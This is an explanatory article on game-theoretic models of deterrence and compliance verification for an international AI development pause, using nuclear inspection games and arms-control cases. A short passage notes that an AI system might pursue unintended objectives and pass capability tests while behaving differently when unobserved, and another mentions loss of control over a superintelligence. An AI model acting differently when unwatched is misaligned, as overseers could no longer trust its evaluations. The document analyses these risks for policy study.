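# Game-Theoretic Models of Deterrence Among AI Developers and the Problem of Verifying Rivals' Compliance

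## Deterrence, arms control and the basic games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. Strategists used it during the Cold War to study nuclear rivals, and researchers have since applied it to the states and companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Here, "developer" means either a state or a company, though the difference often matters because a government can do things to a rival that a company cannot.

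The models start from a developer that wants its rivals to slow down, or would slow down itself if it could be sure they would too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain why a state might be in that position with superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, as advocates of a race claim, but conclude that this is a reason not to race. Rivals who expected such an advantage would have reason to attack the project before it finished. The builders might also lose control of a system strong enough to defeat the armies of great powers. If they kept control, the few people in charge could override their own country's institutions.

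Rivals have restrained themselves by agreement before. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites the US-Soviet limits on strategic arms and the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, and observes that the parties could check compliance in both cases. Specialists use "verification" to mean gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments, and "monitoring" to mean only gathering it. How much verification an AI agreement would need depends on what each side stands to gain by cheating, which the basic games model.

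### Threats and reassurances

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the actor's expected loss from it exceed the expected gain. These expectations weight each possible outcome by its probability, so a small chance of a very large loss can deter as well as a certain small one. The actor also has to believe the threat. Game theorists call a threat credible if whoever made it would want to carry it out when the time came. A government's threat to restart its AI programme if a rival cheats is credible only if the government would rather race than stay paused after discovering the cheating.

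Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit weapons or their use, whether by treaty or by tacit restraint. The definition goes back to Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who wrote in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) of "the possibility of reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies". Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, takes this passage as the founding claim of the field. Schelling and Halperin gave arms control three objectives, quoted in the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2019), which were to avoid wars that neither side wants, reduce the costs and risks of the competition, and limit the violence if war comes anyway. Reducing the number of weapons is not among these objectives, and the abstract of *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same period, leaves open whether arms control must lower the level of armament.

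These writers were most concerned with surprise attack. If weapons strongly favour whoever strikes first and both governments think war is likely, each has a reason to attack even though both prefer peace, because waiting seems to mean being attacked first. Measures that protect both sides' forces from a first strike remove that reason. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, an essay reprinted from the early days of the field, Schelling (2005) treats such measures as part of sound military policy rather than as renunciation.

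Jervis shows that deterrence and arms control are in tension. Both require a state to show that it will take an unwelcome action if, and only if, the other side misbehaves. But in deterrence theory, wars begin when threats are missing or disbelieved, and the usual example is British conciliation before 1939. In arms control theory, wars begin when reassurances are missing or disbelieved, and the standard, if disputed, example is 1914. The practical advice often conflicts, since a build-up that makes a threat believable can make a promise of restraint hard to believe. Two small games model these problems separately.

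### The game of pausing and advancing

Two developers, A and B, each decide once whether to pause the development of more capable AI or to advance, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | C, C | S, T |
| **A advances** | T, S | R, R |

T is the payoff for advancing alone, C for a pause by both, R for a race, and S for pausing alone while the rival advances. The letters are Gan's. (Many textbooks use R for the reward of mutual cooperation, so readers who know that convention should take care.)

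Analysts usually solve such a game by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. In an example with T = 4, C = 3, R = 2 and S = 1, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by advancing if B pauses. If B advances, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by advancing. A therefore does better by advancing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both advance and each receives 2, although a mutual pause would give each 3. The mutual pause is not an equilibrium because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by breaking it. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual advance is its only Nash equilibrium.

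Swapping the top two payoffs, so that C = 4 and T = 3, produces a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game or stag hunt. A developer now prefers to pause if it knows its rival will pause, but still prefers to advance if it knows its rival will advance, since a payoff of 2 is better than 1. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both developers pause and one in which both advance. Which one occurs depends on what each developer believes about the other.

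Let p be the probability that A gives to B's pausing. Pausing then has an expected payoff of 4p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + 3p. Advancing has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Pausing does at least as well when 1 + 3p ≥ 2 + p, that is, when p is at least one half. For any trust dilemma the threshold is

p ≥ (R − S) / [(R − S) + (C − T)].

Only the order of the payoffs mattered in the prisoner's dilemma, but here the size of the gaps between them matters too. The figure of one half comes from the even spacing of the payoffs in this example.

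Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and that because mutual restraint is so much better than a race, a state needs little confidence in its rival's restraint and verification could be far from perfect. The formula partly supports them. Raising C, the payoff from mutual restraint, from 4 to 10 lowers the threshold from one half to one eighth with the other payoffs fixed. But the threshold also depends on S, the payoff to a state that stops alone. With C at 4, lowering S from 1 to −6 raises the threshold to eight ninths. A state that believes in a decisive military advantage has strong reason to set S very low. Katzke and Futerman can answer that such a state should also set R, the payoff when both race, very low because of the danger of war and of losing control, which would narrow the gap between R and S. Their argument therefore depends on whether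 losing to a rival is much worse than racing it, which the premise of a decisive advantage does not settle.

One of their examples shows how much a decision can depend on beliefs. A US government on the verge of superintelligence estimates a 10 percent chance that building it leads to a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China builds the system, and it considers the result equally disastrous, whether that is loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that puts survival first will build. Evidence that lowered the 20 percent estimate below 10 percent would lead the same state to hold back, even though its goals had not changed.

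Which game describes AI depends on whether T exceeds C, that is, whether a developer certain that its rival had stopped would still want to go ahead. Gan assumes it would, because sole control of the technology is worth the added risk, but he acknowledges that he has no evidence for the value he assigns to control. Katzke and Futerman assume it would not. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt. An agreement designed for a prisoner's dilemma will therefore also hold in a stag hunt, though it may include more monitoring than necessary.

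### What detection changes

One such adjustment is the chance of getting caught. Suppose that both developers have agreed to pause, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and that one of them considers a breakout: a secret or sudden advance that breaks the agreement and wins an advantage before the rival can answer. Let q be the detection probability, the chance that the rival finds the violation in time for a response to matter. If it does, it resumes its own programme and the cheat ends up in a race, worth R. Otherwise the cheat gets T. The gamble is worth (1 − q)T + qR, against C for keeping the agreement. Restraint is worth keeping when

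q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

The numerator is the gain from successful cheating over compliance, and the denominator is what a cheat loses by being found out. In the example, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or one half; with Gan's illustrative payoffs, it is about 32 percent. Detection therefore doesn't have to be close to certain, which is encouraging for anyone designing an agreement. But at a q of one half, an attempted breakout would still succeed half the time. Meeting the threshold removes the incentive to cheat but doesn't make cheating impossible, so it offers no protection against a government that misjudges its own interests.

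The condition also assumes that alarms are accurate and responses arrive in time. Suppose monitors would discover 80 percent of violations, but half of the discoveries would come too late to restore the rival's position. Then q is 0.4, which is below the threshold. The time available to respond is the response window, and Gan's model of a pause covers how it shrinks. False alarms, which signal a violation when the other side has complied, lower the payoff from complying because a compliant developer may be punished as if it had cheated. If a compliant developer runs a 10 percent risk that a false alarm will start the race anyway, its payoff drops from 3 to 2.9, and the required q rises from 0.50 to 0.55. Inspection games, which mathematicians first worked out for nuclear testing, are used to study how an inspector should set alarms and ration visits.

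Deterrence also depends on whether the compliant side would respond to a timely alarm. It can race and get R, or stay paused and get S. In the example, R is 2 and S is 1, so its threat to race is credible. If two competing programmes were so dangerous that R fell below S, the compliant side would prefer to stay paused. The cheat would know this, so even perfect detection would not deter it.

Good enough monitoring also turns the game into a trust dilemma. Let q be three quarters. Breaking out against a pausing rival is now worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from a joint pause. The expected payoff from pausing while the other side cheats rises from 1 to 1.75, because the pausing side usually finds out in time. A race still gives 2. Pausing together now ranks first, followed by breaking out, racing and pausing alone, which is the order that defines a trust dilemma. Pausing is a best response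 for A if A expects B to pause with a probability of at least one third. But the race remains an equilibrium, as it does in Gan's fuller model, so two developers who expect the worst of each other will still race even with excellent monitoring.

If the game was a trust dilemma from the start, the detection formula gives a negative number, because a developer gains nothing by cheating on a rival who pauses, even if the cheating goes unnoticed. Evidence of compliance is still useful because it raises p, each side's confidence that the other has stopped. Inspectors then provide reassurance in Jervis's sense, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they would mainly deter cheating.

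### Conduct, capability and goals

The games assume that anyone can tell "pause" from "advance". In practice, an inspector needs something specific to look for, and there are three candidates.

A developer's conduct consists of the data centres it runs, the chips in them and the training runs it has carried out. Much of this leaves physical traces. Katzke and Futerman expect that a superintelligence project would need data centres so large that national intelligence agencies would notice their construction, through satellites or other means. They add in a note that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms reduced the scale of the runs.

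People often want to limit capability, meaning what a system can do. Conduct is only a guide to capability, since two developers with the same chips may produce systems of very different strength. *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause needs a defined capability threshold, which could be set in more than one way. An agreement could freeze each company at its current level, or let the others catch up with the leader and then stop everyone. The post's model is the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Such a deal limits how quickly a party could reach a capability, so checking compliance requires a forecast as well as a measurement.

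Goals are what a rival, or its AI system, is trying to achieve. Judging a rival's goals is an old problem. Jervis distinguishes theories in which two similar states frighten each other into conflict from theories in which one state is simply aggressive, and he credits the arms control breakthroughs of the Gorbachev years more to changes inside the Soviet Union than to technical ingenuity. A rival's goals determine whether its T is larger than its C, and counting its chips cannot reveal that. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of historical arms races that did not end in war, lists four sources of uncertainty that complicate attempts to slow a race: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Better sensors mainly help with imperfect intelligence.

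Unlike a missile, an AI system may pursue objectives that its developer did not intend, so a state could be sincere about an agreement and still be wrong about its own system. Evidence about a developer's compliance, its system's capabilities or the system's objectives does not carry over to the other two. A developer can respect every limit on training and still own a system that is more capable than anyone thinks, and a system can pass every capability test without revealing how it would behave unobserved.

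### The diplomatic position in 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States and China had announced no limit on AI development. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed on a dialogue, with the next meeting due by November, and on a channel for AI incidents, though Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would count (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). President Trump told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He met President Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details of their content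 or timing (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). An incident channel could help the two governments tell false alarms from real ones, but neither has yet promised a pause for the other to verify. The White House held a meeting on audits and internal controls on 3 December, but it concerned an accord with American companies only (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

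## The inspection game and nuclear arms control

The detection condition treated q, the chance of catching a cheat in time, as a fixed number. But q depends on how an inspector uses a limited supply of visits against a party that plans around them. Mathematicians call this problem an inspection game: one party has accepted an obligation and may gain by secretly breaking it. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes it from quality control, where nobody is hiding the faults, and from search problems such as a destroyer hunting a submarine, where the submarine breaks no rule by escaping.

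### Why neither side can afford to be predictable

Suppose an inspector either checks a site or stays away, the inspected party either complies or violates, and a check always detects any violation. Each cell gives the inspector's payoff first and the inspected party's second.

| | Party complies | Party violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector checks** | −1, 0 | −3, −3 |
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −12, 1 |

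The inspector loses 1 by making a visit and 12 if a violation goes undetected. If it detects a violation, it loses 3 including the visit, because it would prefer that no violation had occurred. The inspected party gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 3 if caught.

If the inspected party complies, the inspector does better not to inspect. But if the inspector doesn't inspect, the party does better to violate. The inspector then does better to inspect, which makes compliance the party's better choice again. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, where each side makes a definite choice. It does have one in mixed strategies, where each side chooses at random with set probabilities.

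Let x be the probability that the inspector checks. Violating is worth −3x + 1(1 − x), or 1 − 4x, and complying is worth 0, so the party is indifferent when x is one quarter. Let y be the probability that the party violates. Checking is worth −1(1 − y) − 3y, or −1 − 2y, and not checking is worth −12y, so the inspector is indifferent when y is one tenth. In equilibrium, the inspector checks 25 percent of the time and the party violates 10 percent of the time.

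Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty rises from 3 to 7, the inspector needs to check only one time in eight, but the party still cheats one time in ten. Halving the cost of a visit instead would halve cheating, to one time in twenty. A harsher penalty saves the inspector work without reducing violations. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) re-examines this result with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population.

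The paradox depends on the inspector having no stake in the penalty. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. In equilibrium, the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so a higher fine reduces dodging. Arms inspectors, by contrast, collect no fines. The Munich case also shows how easily a random inspection plan can fail. Fines should have just covered the cost of the checks, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suspected that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors.

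### The test ban and Dresher's game

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first serious work on inspection games in the early 1960s. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), researchers concentrated on a nuclear test ban from about 1961 to 1968. Seismographs pick up many tremors, some of which could be underground explosions, and an inspector with a quota of visits can investigate only a few. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND Corporation memorandum, modelled how the inspector chooses which events to examine. The same model applies to inspecting items from an assembly line under a limit on military production.

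In Dresher's game, the inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods. The inspected party sees each inspection, so it knows how many remain, and it violates at most once. In an example with two periods and one inspection, the party receives +1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for complying throughout. The inspector receives the opposite, so the game is zero-sum.

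In the second period, if the inspector has already used its inspection, the party violates safely and gets +1. If the inspector still has it, the party expects an inspection, complies and gets 0. The party's payoffs from the first period onwards are therefore as follows.

| | Party complies in period 1 | Party violates in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector checks in period 1** | +1 | −1 |
| **Inspector waits** | 0 | +1 |

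If the inspector checks with probability x, complying is worth x to the inspected party and violating is worth −x + (1 − x), or 1 − 2x. These are equal when x is one third. If the party violates with probability y, its average payoff is 1 − 2y when the inspector checks and y when the inspector waits. These are equal when y is also one third. The value of the game to the inspected party is therefore one third. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) gets the same probabilities and the same value, which he writes as −1/3 because he counts payoffs to the inspector.

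Multiplying the probabilities gives a four-in-nine chance that the party complies throughout, a four-in-nine chance that it cheats successfully and a one-in-nine chance that it gets caught. An inspector who can cover half the periods thus catches only one violation in five.

Longer games follow by working backwards in the same way. Let V(n, m) be the value to the inspected party with n periods and m inspections left, and let b be the penalty for a caught violation when a successful one pays 1. Then

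V(n, m) = [V(n−1, m−1) + b·V(n−1, m)] / [1 + b + V(n−1, m−1) − V(n−1, m)],

starting from V(n, 0) = 1, because a party that faces no more inspections can violate safely, and V(n, n) = 0, because an inspector who can check every period deters it. With b = 1, one inspection in three periods gives a value of one half, and two inspections in three periods give one seventh. Von Stengel solves the recursion explicitly. For b = 1, V is the number of ways to choose m things from n − 1, divided by the number of ways to choose at most m things from n. His formula puts the value of five inspections in ten periods at about 0.20, compared with 0.33 for one in two. The same coverage protects better when the inspector can spread it over more periods.

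Von Stengel also lets the party violate several times, with a different reward each time. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the last theft completes a bomb and brings the largest reward. The inspector's best plan does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so an inspector who doesn't know that number can still follow it. This holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward and the game ends when the inspector catches a violation.

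That last condition greatly affects how likely the inspector is to act early. With 20 periods, one inspection and a penalty equal to the gain, von Stengel's inspector visits in the first period with probability 1/21. Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* studies a version in which the party can violate in every period and play continues after it is caught. With the same penalty, 20 periods and one inspection, the inspector in that version visits in the first period with probability 1/2.

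### Announcing the plan

Some cheating remains in the random equilibrium because an inspector that was sure of compliance would stop checking, and the other party would then cheat. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) addresses this problem by letting the inspector announce its mixed strategy in advance. The inspected party can't do the same, because it has already promised to comply and can't openly threaten to break its word.

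In the one-period game, suppose the inspector commits to checking 26 percent of the time. Violating then has an expected payoff of 1 − 4(0.26), or −0.04, so the party complies. The inspector's average payoff rises from −1.2 in the random equilibrium to −0.26, the cost of the inspections, while the party's average payoff is 0 in both cases. The inspector announces how often it will inspect but not when. Keeping the frequency secret would not help, because the party would still expect the equilibrium rate and cheat one time in ten.

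The inspector's commitment has to be binding, because an inspector who expects compliance is tempted to skip the visits, and a party that suspects this will cheat again. Von Stengel therefore describes using a "roulette wheel", or another random device with a verifiable probability, to decide whether an inspection takes place.

Committing to a strategy in advance doesn't help the inspector once its inspections are used up. In the two-period game with one inspection, the inspector commits to inspecting in the first period with probability one third. The inspected party complies in that period, but if the inspection takes place, it violates in the second. Suppose the inspector's loss is 1 from an undetected violation and one half from a caught one. Its average loss is then one third with commitment and two thirds without. The remaining one third comes entirely from the fixed quota of inspections.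 As a possible extension, von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspection with a public random device, so that the party would never know it was safe.

### Safeguards and measurement error

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 changed the problem, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to verify that states without nuclear weapons were not diverting nuclear material from civilian plants. Its main tool was material accountancy. Inspectors take a plant's opening stock of, say, plutonium, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with the closing stock. The two figures never match exactly because every measurement has an error, so a shortfall may be due to diversion or only to measurement error.

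An inspector can raise a false alarm or miss a real violation. Ordinary hypothesis testing weighs these errors against each other on the assumption that no one is trying to influence the result. In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) extend such tests to an opponent who chooses how to violate an agreement, and solve models of accountancy and of checking a party's reported data.

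Suppose the measurement errors in a plant's balance follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. The operator considers diverting 6 kilograms, and the inspector decides how large a shortfall should trigger an alarm.

| Alarm raised above | False alarms when nothing is missing | Chance of detecting a 6 kg diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 kg | 4.5% | 90% |
| 5.0 kg | 0.6% | 69% |
| 7.3 kg | 0.01% | 26% |

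How far the inspector must go depends on the party's payoffs. Let d be its gain from an undetected violation, b its loss from a detected one, f its loss from a false alarm and α the probability of a false alarm. In Avenhaus's model, the party prefers to comply if the detection probability exceeds

(d + fα) / (b + d).

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 3, as in the one-period game, the threshold is barely above 25 percent. The inspector can set the alarm at 7.3 kilograms and almost never accuse an innocent party. With a gain of 9, a penalty of 1 and a false alarm that lowers the party's payoff by one half, the threshold is about 90 percent. The inspector must then lower the alarm to 3.4 kilograms, and about one in 22 inspections of an innocent party will end in a false accusation. Only better instruments can reduce both missed violations and false accusations at once.

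False alarms also bring back the inspector's temptation not to inspect, since checking a compliant party now risks a mistake that harms both. Avenhaus applies Maschler's remedy, in which the inspector always verifies and announces its false alarm rate, set at the lowest level that makes compliance worthwhile. The party then complies, so every alarm is false, but the inspector still has to treat each one as possibly real. If it began to dismiss alarms because none had ever revealed a violation, inspections would no longer deter violations.

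Detection also has to come early, since the IAEA's stated aim is to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". Avenhaus and Krieger, who quote this aim, describe two ways to model it. The payoff can depend on the time between the start of a violation and its discovery, or the inspector can succeed only if it detects the violation by a deadline.

*On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger 2008) models a nuclear plant with a full stocktaking at the end of each year and one extra inspection in between. The operator wants to maximise the time to detection, and the inspector wants to minimise it. Without the extra inspection, an operator who starts cheating in January has a whole year before detection. An inspection on a known date can at best reduce this to about six months, because the operator can start just after it. If the inspector picks the date at random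 from 100 possible dates, with the right probabilities, the expected time falls to 37 percent of the year, or about four and a half months. The inspector never schedules the visit in roughly the last third of the year, because the stocktaking will follow soon enough.

Violations are also easier to deter when the operator can't observe the inspection. In Avenhaus's version of the problem, the gain from a violation grows with the time it goes undetected. With an error-free interim inspection that the operator can observe, deterrence requires a penalty of at least half the gain from a full year's violation. About 37 percent of that gain is enough if the operator can't observe the inspection, as might be the case with remote surveillance.

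### The treaties after 1985

Avenhaus and colleagues identify a further phase beginning in 1985. It includes the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe and the Chemical Weapons Convention, along with the perceived failures of the NPT system in Iraq and North Korea. Researchers turned to how the technical and political sides of verification interact.

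The models fell short in different ways in Iraq and North Korea. Iraq pursued enrichment outside its declared program, and accountancy can't detect a shortfall in undeclared material. In North Korea, inspectors found that the plutonium figures were inconsistent, and in 1993 the government refused them access to two sites that might have explained why. The statistical methods had detected the problem, but other governments still had to decide how to respond.

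Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish between technical and political parameters. An inspector who assumes that a violation will happen and wants to find it quickly needs only technical parameters, such as the probability that a visit detects it. Predicting whether the state will be deterred also requires knowing the state's gains and losses, which are political parameters and cannot be measured with instruments. The inspection schedules are therefore more trustworthy than the predictions of compliance.

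### From nuclear plants to AI development

An AI agreement could apply the technical results wherever inspectors have access to known data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible but that physical inspections can often substitute for them. These inspections would be scarce, and the developer could count them, which is the problem Dresher modelled. Publishing the frequency of inspections but choosing their dates at random would work for data centres as it does for plutonium plants.

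The inspector also needs a complete list of sites, which is less certain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses a figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents, a measure based on one of Nvidia's AI chips, for a facility that outsiders can detect. The figure comes from a single analysis and is not a lower limit on what can be detected, and the paper acknowledges that active concealment needs more study. A gap in the list weakens the whole system because a violator will go where detection is least likely, as Iraq did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore puts a regime's detection probability at roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations at declared data centres but only 20 percent at secret ones, the regime's detection probability is about 20 percent, which is too low to deter even the party in the one-period game.

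The definition of a violation is also less stable than in the nuclear case. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, whereas the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls as chips and algorithms improve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists increasingly efficient computing among the open problems. A limit on the size of training runs would need regular revision, and between revisions a developer could comply with the text while defeating its purpose. A developer might also split a forbidden run into smaller pieces. Von Stengel's model of repeated violations covers part of this problem, but it requires the penalty for each piece to be proportional to its reward, and the reward for the piece that completes a superintelligence might be too large for any penalty to match.

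Nuclear material accountancy has a partial counterpart in computing power. Inspectors could compare the chips a developer has received with those they can find, or the hours the chips ran with the work the developer reports, and they would use the same statistics to choose an alarm level. They might check only a sample of the chips. Accounting for chips can constrain the production of AI systems, but it can't track the systems themselves, because someone can copy a trained model and leave the original in place, whereas removing plutonium from a plant creates a shortfall. Algorithmic discoveries don't create a shortfall either.

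The models' weakest assumption is the penalty, which they represent as a number, b. They end when the inspector catches a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* also ends at detection, without specifying what response would deter a violator. Nuclear material takes time to become a weapon, so an early alarm gives other states a chance to act. With AI, the equivalent delay is the response window, and nobody knows how long it would be. A secret three-month training run would be over before the expected detection time in Krieger's example. In Gan's model, a late breakout gets no response, so the penalty is effectively zero. If the gain is 99 times the penalty, Avenhaus's condition requires a detection probability of at least 99 percent, even without false alarms.

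Inspection games also assume that the inspector has no programme of its own. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China might each inspect the other, and each could have reasons to exaggerate an alarm or hide its own violations. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves out this mutual verification. Inspections might also make the inspected side less safe by revealing its secrets, a danger Coe and Vaynman model. The number of visits, which Dresher took as given, would depend on what the rivals agreed to pay for. In Gan's model, neither government will spend more on verification than it gains from mutual restraint over a race, so the rivals who value restraint least would also have the weakest inspections.

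## Why monitoring can itself threaten security: the Coe and Vaynman model

In the inspection games, a compliant party's only risk from an inspection is a false alarm. Governments often also fear that inspectors who enter a weapons factory or a data centre will learn things unrelated to compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this danger is the main reason states so seldom limit their arms. They point out that fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could always prove its compliance by letting in enough inspectors.

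### Who arms and who watches

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states, A and B, repeatedly divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. Only B can arm, though they get similar results in an online appendix where both states can. In each period, A either offers B a share or takes a costly action against it, such as an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or a build-up of A's own forces. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. If B accepts, it decides whether to try to arm, which is costly and may fail. If B succeeds, A learns of it, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining.

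A cannot see an unsuccessful attempt directly, but detects it with some probability. If B stays closed, this probability depends on A's spies, intercepted communications and satellites. It rises if B admits inspectors, allows overflights or reports on its own activities. The basic model has no false alarms.

If B opens up, A would also do better in a conflict, because inspectors may discover where B's forces are weak, which officials they could recruit or what to bomb. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

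In an arms control deal, B agrees not to arm and A rewards it with better offers. A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B prefers to comply, which sets a minimum level of monitoring. But A must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, which sets a maximum. If A's own intelligence reaches the minimum, the two can make a "closed deal" without inspections. Otherwise they need an "open deal". The model's main proposition is that an open deal exists if and only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

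### A numerical example

Suppose the disputed goods are worth 1 in each period and both states value each period at 90 percent of the one before. Permanent peace is then worth a total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, to the two states. A conflict gives A 6 and B 3, and destroys the remaining 1. If B succeeds in arming, its position is worth 9. Each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and reduces B's payoff by 0.1, measured in the next period's values. With these numbers, A would start a conflict immediately if there were no deal.

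Let G be the amount that A gains and B loses in a conflict because B has opened up to inspectors. A can get 6 + G by fighting an open B, so a deal must give A at least that and can leave B at most 4 − G. But B could expel the inspectors and try to arm. That option is worth −0.1 + 0.1(9) + 0.9(3), or 3.5, to B, because A would respond to a failed attempt with conflict. The deal survives only if 4 − G is at least 3.5, so G can be no more than 0.5.

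B could also cheat while the inspectors are still there. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ and fights, which leaves B with 3 − G. If A misses it, the deal continues and B keeps 4 − G. B prefers to comply when

4 − G ≥ −0.1 + 0.1(9) + 0.9[τ(3 − G) + (1 − τ)(4 − G)],

which simplifies to τ ≥ (4 + G)/9.

Now suppose that A detects 20 percent of attempts on its own, and that G grows in proportion to the extra detection that B's openness provides.

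| A's gain in a conflict per 10 points of extra detection | Minimum detection needed | Maximum safe detection | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.10 | 48% | 70% | Yes |
| 0.25 | 54% | 40% | No |

When A gains 0.10, any level of monitoring between 48 and 70 percent supports a deal. When it gains 0.25, no level does, because inspections thorough enough to deter B would give A too large an advantage. If better satellites let A detect 30 percent of attempts on its own instead of 20, the minimum and maximum levels would meet at 50 percent and a deal would just be possible.

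Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without a trade-off, a deal is always possible however tempting it is for B to arm. But they assume that B has only a small chance of success before A can react. If that chance were 20 percent in the example instead of 10, B could get 4.1 by expelling the inspectors and arming. No deal can give B more than 4, so even perfect monitoring that revealed no other secrets would not make a deal possible. For AI, the conclusion therefore depends on how quickly a rival can react. Coe and Vaynman also treat the budget for monitoring as negligible next to the cost of war, whereas Gan makes it a central constraint.

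### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

The model implies that a state with nothing to hide may still refuse inspections. Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, they attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The most disputed sites were Saddam's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

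The recordings are strong evidence of Saddam's motives. Coe and Vaynman's claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off is much less certain. It requires the United States to have been willing to leave a disarmed Saddam in power, yet the United States was supporting efforts to remove him. The model also assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs, but Coe and Vaynman themselves report that senior American officials didn't understand how dangerous inspections were for Saddam and took his refusals as a sign of hidden weapons. That misunderstanding may explain the war just as well as the trade-off does.

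Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription let armies expand quickly. Allied inspectors had monitored both in defeated Germany, and France wanted inspections in any wider agreement. Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

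This is the best comparison of the three, because the same governments made different choices about different weapons in the same years, and their internal papers record why. Coe and Vaynman also considered whether governments had simply chosen to limit offensive weapons, and found little support for this in the documents. But the British worried partly that France, a friendly power, would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it, whereas in the model the danger comes from a rival that uses what it learns to fight or to arm.

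Coe and Vaynman compare failed Cold War negotiations with later successes. In 1964, the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces, but the United States wanted inspections and the Soviet Union rejected them. In 1972, they agreed in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) to limit missile launchers, which satellites could count by then. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required inspections because the missiles it covered were small and mobile. American negotiators first demanded access "anytime, anywhere", but officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American plants, and the two sides settled on narrower inspections. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorder in the armed forces.

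These comparisons are weaker because so much else changed between the talks. The Soviet Union opposed the 1964 freeze partly because it had fewer weapons, and Gorbachev came to power before the final INF negotiations. Public statements are also a poor guide, since American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, confident that Moscow would refuse. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials thought of inspections, and officials who had decided they wanted an agreement may have worried less about its risks.

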